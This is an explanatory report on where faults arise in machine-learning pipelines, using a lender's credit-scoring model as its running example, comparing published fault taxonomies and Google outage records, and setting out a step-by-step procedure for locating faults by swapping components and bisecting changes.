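# Where Machine-Learning Faults Arise in a Pipeline, and Who Can Diagnose Them

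## The parts of a machine-learning pipeline and the people who maintain them

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives part of its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. This process produces a model. *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers* (2026) defines an ML-based system as software whose behaviour depends partly on a learned model and on the accompanying data and deployment pipeline. The pipeline runs from data collection through training to the system that answers requests. A fault anywhere in the pipeline can cause bad answers, and in most organisations different people maintain different parts of it.

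### From loan records to a live score

A small lender might want to score each new applicant by the estimated chance that the person will repay. The work starts with data collection. The lender pulls records of past loans from its own database and buys payment histories from a credit bureau. It also needs a label for each past loan, which is the outcome the model should predict. In this case, the label is whether the borrower repaid.

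Feature preparation turns these records into numbers. A feature is one input to the model, such as yearly income or months since the last late payment. The code that computes features relies on input assumptions, conditions that incoming data must meet, such as income being yearly and in dollars. The lender has to prepare both the historical records and every live application. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) describes an example pipeline for predicting taxi tips that sends training and live data through the same cleaning and feature-generation steps. A lender that writes separate code for each risks training–serving skew, a difference between how data is prepared in training and in live use. If the training table holds yearly income but the live form sends monthly income, the model receives an income of $5,000 for an applicant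 who earns $60,000 a year.

The design choices come next. The architecture is the form of the calculation that turns features into a score. It can be a single weighted sum or a neural network that chains many such sums in layers. The loss function is the formula that measures the gap between predictions and true outcomes as one number. Hyperparameters are settings that someone chooses before training, rather than values learned during it.

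A training run combines all of this with the historical data and writes out a saved model, a file of mostly numbers. The serving system is the software and hardware that run the trained model. It loads the file, computes the applicant's features and returns a score. It also has other settings: the score above which the lender approves a loan, the version of each software library, the number format for the arithmetic and, in systems built on language models, the written instructions that accompany each request.

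Those settings alone can change a model's answers. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) had a small language model approve or deny 69,370 real mortgage records, first in high-precision arithmetic and then in a common serving set-up that uses eight-bit numbers. They kept the model, records and approval threshold fixed, although the eight-bit format also rounds the model's weights. Between the two set-ups, 1,789 decisions changed, about 2.6%. Each set-up gave the same decisions when rerun, so the difference came from the configuration, not chance. The model ranked mortgage applications poorly to begin with, and the 2.6% figure is weak evidence of how often a working credit system would be affected.

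*A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems* (Nguyen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) divides development into nine stages and lists the artefacts they produce, from collected data to the deployed model. For diagnosis, an artefact is anything a repair may have to change. The list includes the test data and the evaluation metrics, which are easy to forget. If those are wrong, a team can release a bad model without knowing it. A fault at one stage can also cause faults at later stages. In *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk about a machine-learning platform at Google, McGlohon adds that changes enter each part through new code, new configuration and new data. A part can therefore start to malfunction when nobody has touched its code.

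### What training does

Suppose the loan model is the simplest kind, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products to a constant called the bias. Google's *Linear regression*, a course module, writes this as y′ = b + w₁x₁ + …, where y′ is the prediction. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights, so the first scores are useless. The program compares them with the actual outcomes. If the model gave 0.4 to a borrower who repaid, which counts as 1, the gap is 0.6, and a loss function that squares the gap gives 0.36. The program averages this loss over many borrowers, works out which way to move each weight to lower the average, and moves each one a little in that direction. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, until the loss stops falling. This procedure, called gradient descent, sets the weights without a person writing any of them. The size of each step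 depends on a hyperparameter called the learning rate.

### Why working code can produce a bad model

Because the weights come from examples, a program with no mistakes can still produce a bad model. If the lender's records cover only years when almost everyone repaid, training will fit the model to those years. If clerks recorded some repaid loans as defaults, training will fit the model to those errors too. Nguyen and colleagues note that even a small share of wrong labels can harm a model, especially when data are scarce.

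The program can also contain a mistake that does not stop it from running. *torchtest2* (2026), an evaluation of an automatic checker for models, includes a real program that shuffled its inputs and labels independently. In the loan example, this would match applicants with other applicants' outcomes. Training would still finish, the loss would fall somewhat as the model learned to predict the average repayment rate, and the saved file would look normal.

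The *fault* is the defect, in this case the line that shuffles. The *failure* is the wrong behaviour that users or monitors observe as a result, which here is that reliable and unreliable applicants get nearly the same score. A *mitigation* is an action that stops the harm, such as going back to last month's model, whether or not anyone has found the fault.

### Silent faults

The shuffling mistake is a silent fault, meaning it raises no error and shows up only as worse output or slower learning. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) defines silent bugs in model-building libraries in much the same way, as wrong computation with no crash, hang or error message.

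Equifax, a US credit bureau, had a fault of this sort in live use, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement in which the company neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed code on the server that ran its scoring models. Some of the models' inputs depend on dates, such as whether a consumer has ever been 60 days late on a credit card, and the new code calculated them from a fixed date instead of the current one. Until April 8, the models ran on the wrong inputs and returned ordinary-looking scores. By Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026) reports that a judge gave preliminary approval to a class-action settlement in August 2026. Equifax denies wrongdoing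 and has said that the information in consumers' credit files did not change. If so, inspecting the files or the models would not have revealed the fault, because it was in the step between them.

No general test exists for silent faults. As *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains, what counts as a correct result depends on the function, its input and the context of the call, so a check that works in one place does not carry over to another. In lending, faults are also hard to detect because the lender learns whether a borrower repays only months or years after the model produces a score.

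### Nondeterminism

Nondeterminism means that repeated runs with the same stated inputs and settings can give different results. It can occur in a system with no fault.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example from September 2025. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large language model 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off so that the model would always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

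This happens because a server groups requests into batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). When two continuations are almost equally likely, a tiny difference is enough to swap their ranking. When the researchers substituted routines that keep the order of addition the same at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, makes sampling repeatable, but numerical effects of this kind require changes to the serving system.

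Training the same model repeatedly can also give different results. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports that when an image classifier was trained 50 times from the same seed, its test accuracy still varied about three-quarters as much as it did with different seeds. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites earlier work by Pham and colleagues in which deliberate randomness in training, such as random starting weights, changed accuracy by up to 10.8%. This variation matters to lenders because, as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out, the code for training a credit model yields a distribution of possible scores for each person. A person has a single score only after someone picks one of the possible models.

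One changed answer is not enough to prove a fault, or one good answer after a repair to prove that the repair worked.

### Who can inspect and change what

A *data engineer* builds and maintains the systems that collect, transform and deliver data. At the lender, the data engineer can open the source tables, count rows and missing values, read the logs of the overnight jobs and change the code that computes features. An *ML expert* designs, trains and evaluates models. ML experts can plot the loss over a training run, test the model on loans it was not trained on, and change the architecture, the loss function, the hyperparameters or the selection of training data. An *operations engineer* keeps deployed systems running. This group includes site reliability engineers. Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded their discipline at Google, describes it as what happens when "you ask a software engineer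 to design an operations function." Operations engineers can see which server answered each request and which version it was running, and they can roll back a release, divert traffic or change a setting.

There is some evidence that people also monitor different things. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, most of them in banking, financial technology and online retail. In four of the sessions, participants said that data engineering teams usually checked the quality of data tables. ML teams mainly monitored the model's predictions. However, none of the 37 gave their role as data engineer, so this is the division of labour as seen by people who work on the models.

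Job titles are a poor guide to who maintains which part of a pipeline. According to *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026), people at Meta sometimes use "ML Engineer" interchangeably with "Research Engineer" or even "Software Engineer". *AI Application Operations* (2026) assigns deploying and maintaining models at scale to the machine learning engineer, which is largely operations work in the sense used here. *Beyond Job Titles* (2026), a study of job advertisements, found that the same title covers both developing models and running them inside applications. One person may fill all three roles in a small team, and sometimes in a larger firm. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), an interview study in the semiconductor industry, found data scientists who ran the entire pipeline because most teams had no dedicated data engineers or ML engineers. A person's access and skill matter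 in an investigation, and their job title may not show either.

### The life of an issue

An issue is first detected when a monitor raises an alert or a person complains. One participant told Leest and colleagues that "our colleagues are our monitoring tool". Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from the company's book on site reliability, recommends that a report include the expected behaviour, the actual behaviour and, if possible, a way to reproduce it. In lending, the expected behaviour can be hard to state because late labels hide a drop in accuracy for months, and the lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

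The next step is triage, in which someone decides how urgent the issue is and which team should take it. To diagnose the fault, the investigator forms hypotheses about the cause and tests them, either by comparing each with what the system is doing or by making a controlled change and watching the result. Mitigation often comes before diagnosis. Google tells its engineers that in a major outage they should resist the instinct to look for the cause first and instead get the system working as well as it can, saving the logs as they do so because a rollback can wipe out the evidence. Repair changes the artefact that contains the fault. People can easily mistake a mitigated issue for a repaired one, since the complaints stop in both cases.

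The awkward step is triage, because it requires a guess about location before anyone has made a diagnosis. Suppose the lender finds on Monday that it is approving far fewer applicants than the week before. Any of these faults would do it:

| Part | A fault that would cut approvals | Who can usually inspect and change it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The credit bureau's file arrives half empty and a script fills the gaps with zeros | Data engineer |
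| Feature preparation | The live form sends monthly income instead of yearly | Data engineer |
| Architecture | A redesigned model has no input for a co-signer's income | ML expert |
| Loss function | A new formula penalises missed defaults far too heavily | ML expert |
| Hyperparameters | A tiny learning rate leaves the weights close to their starting values | ML expert |
| Training run | A defective processor corrupts some of the weights | Operations engineer |
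| Saved model | The release script ships an outdated file | Operations engineer |
| Serving system | Some servers still run last month's feature code | Operations engineer |
| Surrounding settings | Someone raises the approval threshold by mistake | Operations engineer or the business team |

Predictions can also go wrong when every component works as designed. In Shankar and Parameswaran's taxi example, this happens because a recession makes riders tip less. A recession could also make a lender's predictions wrong.

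Leest and colleagues repeatedly found that one team noticed a problem that another team's part of the pipeline had caused. ML teams saw odd predictions caused by corrupted data from outside suppliers, tables that a failed data job had not refreshed, or outdated configurations. One team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives through several stages of the pipeline to a configuration change at the point where source data came in.

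## Where recorded faults fall, and how the records differ

Whoever does triage at the lender could base the first guess on where earlier faults occurred. If most faults elsewhere were in the data, it would make sense to send each complaint to the data engineer first and accept being wrong some of the time. Researchers and companies have published records of faults that might support such a rule. The records differ on which location is most common, and much of the difference comes from who recorded the faults and why.

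### Public posts and interviews

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) classifies faults in programs that use deep learning (neural networks with many layers). The researchers read 1,059 items from GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss bugs, and Stack Overflow, where they ask each other questions, and found 149 that described a fault specific to deep learning. They then interviewed 20 people, half of them researchers and half practitioners, and tagged each relevant problem that came up, which added 226 entries. They sorted all 375 entries into 92 types under five headings.

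*Model* covers the structure of the network, for example too many layers or the wrong kind of layer. *Tensors and inputs* covers arrays of numbers, called tensors, that have the wrong shape, type or format, such as a 5-by-5 array passed to a step that needs a 5-by-10 one. *Training*, the largest heading, covers the quality and preparation of the training data, the hyperparameters, the loss function and the testing of the trained model. *GPU usage* covers mistakes in handling graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in deep learning. *API* covers misuse of the functions in a framework, which is a library for building models. The study covered the frameworks TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch.

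None of the headings covers the serving system, live data or the release of a new model. The study was about building models, so its counts don't measure how often faults occur in those later parts of the pipeline. They would not help the lender decide whether to suspect the approval threshold.

Even within model building, the public items and the interviews differ sharply. Three tags for wrongly shaped data account for 43 of the 149 public items (29%) but only 7 of the 226 interview entries (3%). Four tags for training data (missing preparation steps, wrong preparation steps, too little data and wrong labels) account for 14 public items (9%) and 63 interview entries (28%). Ten public items concerned misuse of a framework's functions, which nobody mentioned in an interview. Under the training heading as a whole, the interviews supplied about four times as many tags as the websites did. This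 is partly because the interviews produced about one and a half times as many entries overall, but training faults still made up two to three times as large a share of the interview entries as of the public items.

Humbatova and colleagues explain the gap by noting that people cannusually solve a training problem by asking a question on Stack Overflow or opening an issue on GitHub. A shape fault often stops the program with an error message, and a stranger can spot the mistake in a few lines of code. Someone whose model runs but is inaccurate would have to share the dataset, which may be confidential, and hope that a volunteer had time to retrain the model. Some shape faults raise no error, however, as when one interviewee loaded images with the colour channels first instead of last and got what they called "a silent bug".

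The way the researchers selected posts probably widened the gap. They kept only Stack Overflow questions with an accepted answer and took the 1,000 most viewed for each framework. A person who never finds out why a model is bad has no answer to accept, and the most viewed questions are likely to be ones beginners run into. Some interviewees, who were among the site's top answerers, agreed that its questions do not fully represent the problems of people working on real projects, and one called the two "completely different worlds".

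The interviews are also biased. The interviewers opened with a general question about problems and bugs, but then asked specifically about training data, model structure, hyperparameters, the loss function and hardware. Asking people about training data tends to remind them of problems with it. The entries also count mentions, about a dozen per interview, and a mention could refer to a single brief problem or to years of trouble. The 28% is therefore no better than the 9% as an estimate of how often training data are at fault.

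The taxonomy also deliberately leaves out ordinary programming bugs. The researchers first checked a random sample of 100 GitHub items about fixing faults and found that 97 were such bugs, with no connection to deep learning. They then discarded every item that did not contain at least one of 105 relevant words, such as "layer" or "train". This was reasonable for a study of deep-learning faults, but it means the taxonomy cannot be used to estimate what share of a project's faults involve machine learning. The researchers also classed faults caused by a new version of a framework as generic, although incompatible versions were among the interviewees' main concerns.

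### What this means for issue trackers and repair tools

A company's own issue tracker, the database where staff log problems, has similar gaps. Suppose the lender's feature code crashes twice a month. Each crash produces a ticket with an error message, and someone closes it the same day. Meanwhile, an ML expert spends three weeks correcting wrong labels and logs the work as one ticket called "improve model", or does not log it. A manager who counts tickets by location will conclude that feature code is the lender's main problem. Silent faults are especially likely to be missing from the tracker, because staff can only log problems they notice.

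To get real rates, the lender has to start from a list that does not depend on who chose to complain. It could draw a random sample of past releases and ask all the teams involved what went wrong with each. It should also record each fault's location after the repair, because the location on a new ticket is only the guess from triage. That guess may be wrong, since according to *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), a set of notes for a Stanford course, a large percentage of what looks on a dashboard like a change in the outside world comes from internal errors, such as missing values filled in wrongly by code or an outdated version of the model.

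The bias in public posts also affects benchmarks, the collections of faulty programs and their corrected versions on which researchers test their tools. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) examined five benchmarks containing 490 faults in total. It gives a breakdown by source for four of them, in which 299 of 390 faults came from Stack Overflow, although some faults appear in more than one benchmark. Removing unsuitable entries left 314 faults, of which 143 came from a single benchmark built to test the automatic repair of tensor shapes.

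Only 58 of the 314 faults met all four of the study's conditions for realism. The faulty code, the fix and the training data each had to match the original post or bug report, and the data also had to be realistic rather than, say, random numbers. The researchers then dropped the data conditions for tensor faults, which gave them 165 faults to try, and reproduced 86. Doing well on these benchmarks mainly shows that a tool can handle the faults people post about, and the same tool may do much worse on bad labels.

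Debugging research in general shows some sign of the same imbalance. Nguyen and colleagues matched published debugging techniques to the 2019 taxonomy and found that 52.6% of the issues from GitHub and 70.3% of the problems raised in interviews had no technique that addressed them. These unaddressed problems often involved preparing data for a particular field, such as medicine, where general-purpose tools are less useful.

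### How much work each kind of fault takes

A rare fault can matter more than a common one if it takes weeks to deal with. To check their taxonomy, Humbatova and colleagues surveyed 21 developers who had not taken part in the interviews. The developers reported which of 15 categories of fault they had ever encountered, and rated the severity of each and the effort needed to identify and fix it. The table shows ten of the categories, in order of effort.

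| Category of fault | Had met it | Of those, rated it high effort | Of those, rated it critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| Training process | 68% | 54% | 46% |
| Hyperparameters | 86% | 44% | 11% |
| Preparation of training data | 86% | 33% | 28% |
| Loss function | 65% | 31% | 31% |
| GPU usage | 52% | 27% | 27% |
| API | 67% | 21% | 29% |
| Model type and properties | 81% | 19% | 13% |
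| Wrong tensor shape | 67% | 0% | 21% |
| Missing, redundant or wrong layer | 24% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on very few people. The 78% for training data is consistent with 14 answers out of 18, and the 0% for tensor shape with none out of 14. The bottom row is based on five people. If the respondents were a random sample of developers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 91% for training data and from 0% to about 22% for tensor shape. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference is probably real. The order of the rows in between is much less certain, because the gap between training process and hyperparameters would close if one or two people had answered differently. The respondents were also not a random sample, since 13 of the 21 were personal contacts of the researchers.

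The question also combined finding the fault with fixing it. The most frequent complaint about training data was that there was too little of it, which a team can discover in a minute and then spend a year collecting more. So the 78% is decent evidence that problems with training data take a lot of effort to deal with, but weak evidence that they are hard to diagnose. With hyperparameters, finding the fault probably takes more effort than fixing it. Changing a learning rate means editing one number, so most of the effort must go into the repeated training runs that show which number to change.

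Effort and severity do not always go together. Nobody rated a wrong tensor shape as high effort, yet about a fifth of those who had encountered one called it critical. Hyperparameter faults took a lot of work, but few people considered their consequences critical. In triage, severity helps to decide how urgent a complaint is, while effort is more useful for deciding how many people to assign once someone has located the fault.

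### Outages in one Google pipeline

Records from live systems show faults in other places. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience with such systems. They concluded that most of the outages were not specific to machine learning and were "more related to the distributed character of the pipeline". In a distributed pipeline, many computers share the work, so a job can fail because one machine is slow, unavailable or out of sync with the others.

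According to the course notes *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, 60 of the 96 failures that Papasian and Underwood reviewed had causes not directly related to machine learning. Most of those 60 came from errors in the software that schedules and coordinates jobs or from errors in the data pipeline, such as joining data from several sources incorrectly.

In a 2021 talk on Google's machine-learning platform, McGlohon summarised the same review by saying that 30% of the outages were "inherent to ML" and 40% were "inherent to distributed systems". One outage can count towards both percentages, because Papasian and Underwood classified the outages in two separate ways, as ML or non-ML and as distributed or non-distributed. The percentages therefore can't be added to show that 70% of the outages had one of these causes and 30% had some other kind. Suppose a company splits the training of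 a model across 50 machines, and one of them keeps sending updates based on old weights. The model gets worse both because of how gradient descent works and because the machines are out of step, so the outage could reasonably count as both.

The two shares can therefore overlap, but neither the review's abstract nor McGlohon's slide gives the number of outages with both labels. Between 0% and 30% of all outages could have both, which would leave between 30% and 60% with neither. Plain software bugs and wrong settings could account for many of those. McGlohon's examples of what usually goes wrong include a new release that nobody had tested properly, an overloaded server and two systems that interact in an unexpected way.

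The figures do not quite agree. If 60 of the 96 outages were not directly related to machine learning, then 36 were, which is 37.5% rather than 30%, a difference of about seven outages. Perhaps "inherent to ML" was a stricter test than "directly related to ML", or the two summaries drew on slightly different sets of outages. On either figure, machine learning itself was behind roughly a third of the outages.

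The records define machine-learning faults differently, so they don't show that data are rarely the problem. The Google review counted an incorrect join between two data sources as a non-ML cause, while Humbatova and colleagues put badly prepared training data under training, as a fault specific to deep learning. The course notes report the Google count, but a few paragraphs later they list "data collection and processing problems" among the failures specific to machine learning. The difference is hard to settle because, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction* points out, missing and badly formatted data are among the most common failures in training pipelines but also occur in ordinary data pipelines. If the credit bureau sends the lender a half-empty file, one record would count a data fault specific to machine learning and another an ordinary software fault, but the lender would need a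 data engineer either way.

Outage reviews also have a selection problem, opposite to the one in interviews. Staff record an outage when it is serious enough to declare an incident. Training jobs that stop and servers that time out easily qualify. A model that wrong labels have made two percentage points less accurate may run for years without anyone declaring an incident. Underwood (2021) says that model quality is hard to monitor and that, as a result, "many incidents are detected first in public". Faults that nobody detects are missing from the count, and silent faults are more likely than crashes to be among them.

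The Google pipeline was also unusual in that it was very large, ran continuously, and had site reliability engineers looking after it. A lender that trains one model a month on a single machine has no job scheduler to fail and will see fewer distributed failures, but it may also have weaker checks on its data. The course notes predict that the share of ordinary software failures will fall across the industry as tools for running machine learning mature, but they include no later count to test this.

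### Language models

The 2019 taxonomy and the Google review both describe systems from before language models became a common component of other software. A company that builds on a language model today often did not train it, and may contribute mostly written instructions and settings. None of the taxonomy's five headings obviously covers a badly worded instruction or a fault in a model that another company trained.

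*Reliable Data for Large ML Models* (McGlohon, 2023) describes where large models are exposed to bad data. A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text. Others then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of high-quality examples, often with ratings from people. A fault in the base model can make every model derived from it wrong. If ten teams use the same faulty base model and each logs the failure it sees, a tracker will show ten faulty models, even though there is only one fault and it is in a part of the pipeline that none of the teams can inspect. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, so each wrong label does more harm.

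McGlohon's list of the people involved is also longer than the three roles this report defines. It includes prompt writers, data labellers, model evaluators and the managers of human raters, and their requirements for the data can conflict. Still, McGlohon concludes that keeping data reliable for language models is very similar to keeping it reliable for any other service, except that mistakes are much more expensive. The talk is about risks and contains no count of faults, so it adds places to look for faults but doesn't show how often they arise in each.

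The location of a fault can depend on who keeps the record, as an incident at OpenAI illustrates. The company runs a service that turns text into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a program compare texts by meaning. Customers often store these lists and use them for search. OpenAI reported on its status page that a misconfiguration of its internal systems had degraded about 20% of embedding requests over eight hours, and it advised customers to recompute any embeddings from that period. In OpenAI's records, the fault is in the settings of a serving system, and correcting the settings repairs it. A customer with poor search results would find bad data in its own database, and that data would stay bad after OpenAI corrected the settings.

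The table compares the main counts. The last column gives the most common fault location in each record, but the records do not all cover the same parts of the pipeline.

| Source | Population | Period | Commonest location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humbatova and colleagues, public items | 149 deep-learning faults from GitHub and Stack Overflow | Up to 2019 | Shape of tensors and inputs (at least 43 of 149) |
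| Humbatova and colleagues, interviews | 226 problems mentioned by 20 researchers and practitioners | Up to 2019 | Training, above all the data and their preparation |
| Humbatova and colleagues, survey | 21 developers, 13 of them personal contacts of the researchers | Up to 2019 | Training data (95% had met such a fault) |
| Jahangirova and colleagues | 314 faults from five research benchmarks | Benchmarks published 2018–2023 | Shape of tensors (at least 143 of 314) |
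| Papasian and Underwood | 96 outages of one large Google pipeline | About 15 years up to 2020 | Outside machine learning (60 of 96), mostly job coordination and data pipelines |

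## Narrowing a complaint to one part of the pipeline

Any of the nine faults listed earlier could explain the lender's sudden drop in approvals, and published counts can't show which one did, so someone has to test for it. Starting with a few comparisons that each rule out several parts at once is usually quicker than having specialists check each part, which could take days. The procedure has five steps: recording what was running, reproducing the failure, listing what changed, swapping one part at a time, and halving the list of suspect changes.

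### Recording and reproducing the failure

The record should identify what was running when the failure happened. For the lender, it should include the saved model, the snapshot of data that trained it, the versions of the feature code and of every software library, the settings (including the approval threshold) and the type of server. For a system built on a language model, it should also include the full text of the model's instructions. Shankar and Parameswaran recommend logging each component's inputs and outputs, along with their provenance (the data and code that produced them). With such a log, an investigator can look up the income figure that the model received for a given applicant.

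Reports of faults rarely contain all this. In *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024), researchers reproduced 148 deep-learning bugs by hand, and for almost all of them had to supply pieces missing from the reported code, such as input data, the network or the hyperparameters. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) describes a tool that tries to reproduce bugs in AI agents automatically. Problems with the environment, typically libraries that would not install, alone accounted for 74% to 96% of the failed attempts, depending on which of three language models ran the tool. Some of these problems were the tool's own, such as running out of disk space, so the figures overstate how much information the bug reports lacked.

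The record of a failed request should also include the hardware it ran on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested language models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the most likely next token. One model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of up to 9% across the combinations with a common 16-bit number format, but hardly varied with 32-bit numbers. An engineer who reruns a failed request on a different GPU may therefore get a different answer for reasons unrelated to the fault.

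The investigator next sends the saved request to the recorded configuration to see whether the failure comes back. One attempt is not enough when answers vary between runs. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the number of runs needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so a failure that occurs in 1% of runs takes about 300. If the failure keeps happening on the live system but never in a test copy, the copy must differ from the live system in some way that the record missed, and the investigator should look for that difference first.

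The third step is to list everything that changed between the last time the system worked and the first time it failed, including software releases, settings, library upgrades, new servers, new file formats from suppliers and shifts in who uses the system.

Good evidence from ordinary software supports starting with recent changes. *BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) traced each of 8,172 bug reports from the GCC compiler, the Linux kernel and the MariaDB database to the commit (a saved set of code changes) that had introduced the bug. Half of these commits were in the most recent 0.69% of the project's history at the time of the report. In GCC's history of about 222,000 commits, that is still about 1,500 commits. Silent faults in machine learning may also be older when someone reports them, because people are less likely to notice a slightly worse model than a compiler that crashes.

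### Swapping one part at a time

Timing alone is weak evidence, since several things may have changed in the same week. The fourth step is to replace one part with a version known to work and keep everything else fixed.

*Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) gives a simple example with two datasets, three learning methods and two versions of a library, where a score below 0.6 counts as a failure.

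| Run | Dataset | Learning method | Library version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iris | Logistic regression | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Digits | Decision tree | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Iris | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Digits | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Digits | Gradient boosting | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 6 | Digits | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 7 | Iris | Decision tree | 2.0 | 0.1 |

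Gradient boosting was the only method that failed in the first three runs, but run 3 also used a newer library, so either could have caused the failure. An ML expert who stopped there might have spent a week adjusting gradient boosting. Gradient boosting worked with the old library in run 5, which rules it out as the cause, and the other methods failed with the newer library in runs 6 and 7.

Swapping parts one at a time also takes much less work than testing every combination. Twenty settings with two values each have 1,048,576 combinations. *BugDoc* (2020) presents a method that finds at least one cause in time proportional to the number of settings, provided that each cause is a single setting or a single combination of settings.

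In a live system, four swaps cover most of the pipeline. The table gives the locations that each result rules out.

| Swap | If the failure remains | If the failure disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Run last week's saved inputs through today's system | Rules out this week's incoming data and any change in the applicants | Rules out faults in the system that affect all inputs |
| Load the old model on the new servers | Rules out the new model file and the training behind it | Rules out faults in live data, features, servers or settings that would harm any model |
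| Replace the live path's features with the training path's, computed from the same saved inputs | Rules out training–serving skew for those inputs | Rules out the model and servers; the two preparation paths disagree |
| Run the same model and features in a trusted reference implementation | Rules out the serving software and hardware | Rules out the model file and the features |

Replaying old inputs is a good first test for the lender because it shows whether the system or the applicants changed. If last week's applications get the same approvals as before, the cause is probably in this week's inputs. The lender has to replay the raw records, including the credit bureau's file as it was at the time. It also has to set the clock back, because date-dependent features like those at Equifax would otherwise change even without a fault.

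The next easiest test is usually to run the old model on the new servers, as long as someone kept the file. If approvals stay low, nobody needs to examine the new architecture or training run. If they recover, the new model is involved but may not be the only cause, so the lender should also run the new model on the old servers. Suppose the new servers use eight-bit numbers, and only the new model is sensitive to the rounding. The only combination that fails is then the new model on the new servers. The first test alone would suggest that the model is the sole cause, whereas the second would show that the fault also depends on the servers.

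For the third swap, the lender takes a few hundred raw applications, runs them through both the code that prepares training data and the code that prepares live data, and compares the results column by column. Before the model runs, this would expose a column that holds monthly income when it should hold yearly income. Matching columns can still be wrong, because a mistake in a function that both paths share would produce the same wrong number in each.

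A reference implementation is a simple, trusted program that runs the same model, usually more slowly. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) at Amazon used one to investigate a drop in accuracy. They tested a language model with 70 billion parameters whose weights had been compressed to four bits. In the serving program vLLM, its accuracy was 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. Compression could have explained some of the drop, although two smaller models lost less than two percentage points when compressed in the same way. The researchers then spot-checked the compressed model in another program, transformers, and found a much smaller drop. They concluded that vLLM probably had a bug.

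The reference must use the same settings as the live system, or the comparison will change several parts at once. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) therefore defines the task as checking whether a hosted model behaves like a trusted deployment "under a stated configuration". Running such a reference can be expensive. The paper notes that the smallest recommended set-up for Kimi K2, a large open model, has 16 GPUs for long inputs.

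The investigator also should not expect identical answers from every run. Kübler and colleagues reran a smaller model without changing anything, then changed the serving program, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU in turn. Each time, between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers switched between right and wrong, but overall accuracy barely moved. The investigator therefore has to look for a drop in accuracy too large to be explained by chance.

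### Halving the list of changes

Suppose the swaps point to the feature code, which has had 64 changes since it last worked. Testing the changes in turn could take 64 tests, but bisection takes six. The engineer first tests the version after change 32. If it fails, one of the first 32 changes introduced the fault, and if it works, one of the last 32 did. Each later test halves the changes that remain. Bisecting n changes takes about log₂ n tests, so even GCC's whole history would take about 18.

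The midpoint is the best place to test only if all changes are equally likely to be at fault. Recent changes are more likely to be responsible, so Gao and colleagues estimated each change's probability of being at fault from how old past faults had been when users reported them, then tested at the point that split the total probability in half. This cut the number of tests by about 26% on average.

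The same idea works for settings that have no order in time. An engineer can switch off half of the recent optional features and see whether the failure stops, as long as the other half can run without them. Changes to training take longer to test because each test may require retraining a model. If training takes a day, six tests take six days, so it makes sense to first rule out the possible causes that are quicker to test.

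Bisection assumes that once the fault enters, every later version fails. Bendík, Beneš and Černá (*Finding Regressions in Projects under Version Control Systems*, 2017) point out that developers may introduce a fault, fix it by accident and introduce it again later. Bisection may then find the earlier introduction instead of the one causing the current failure. According to *Time Travel* (2025), the assumption rarely holds in practice, partly because tests can give different results on different runs.

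Nondeterminism is a serious problem because a single wrong result sends the search into the wrong half, and ordinary bisection never goes back. If each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten tests are all correct is about 60%. Each test therefore needs enough questions to be reliable, and the number depends on how large a drop the investigator is trying to detect.

### Why averages hide faults

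Suppose a company wants to know whether accuracy has fallen from p₁ to p₂. It puts one set of questions to the old system and a separate set to the new one. A standard formula gives the number of questions needed in each set, or arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. The part in square brackets measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the drop, so a drop half as large takes about four times as many questions to detect.

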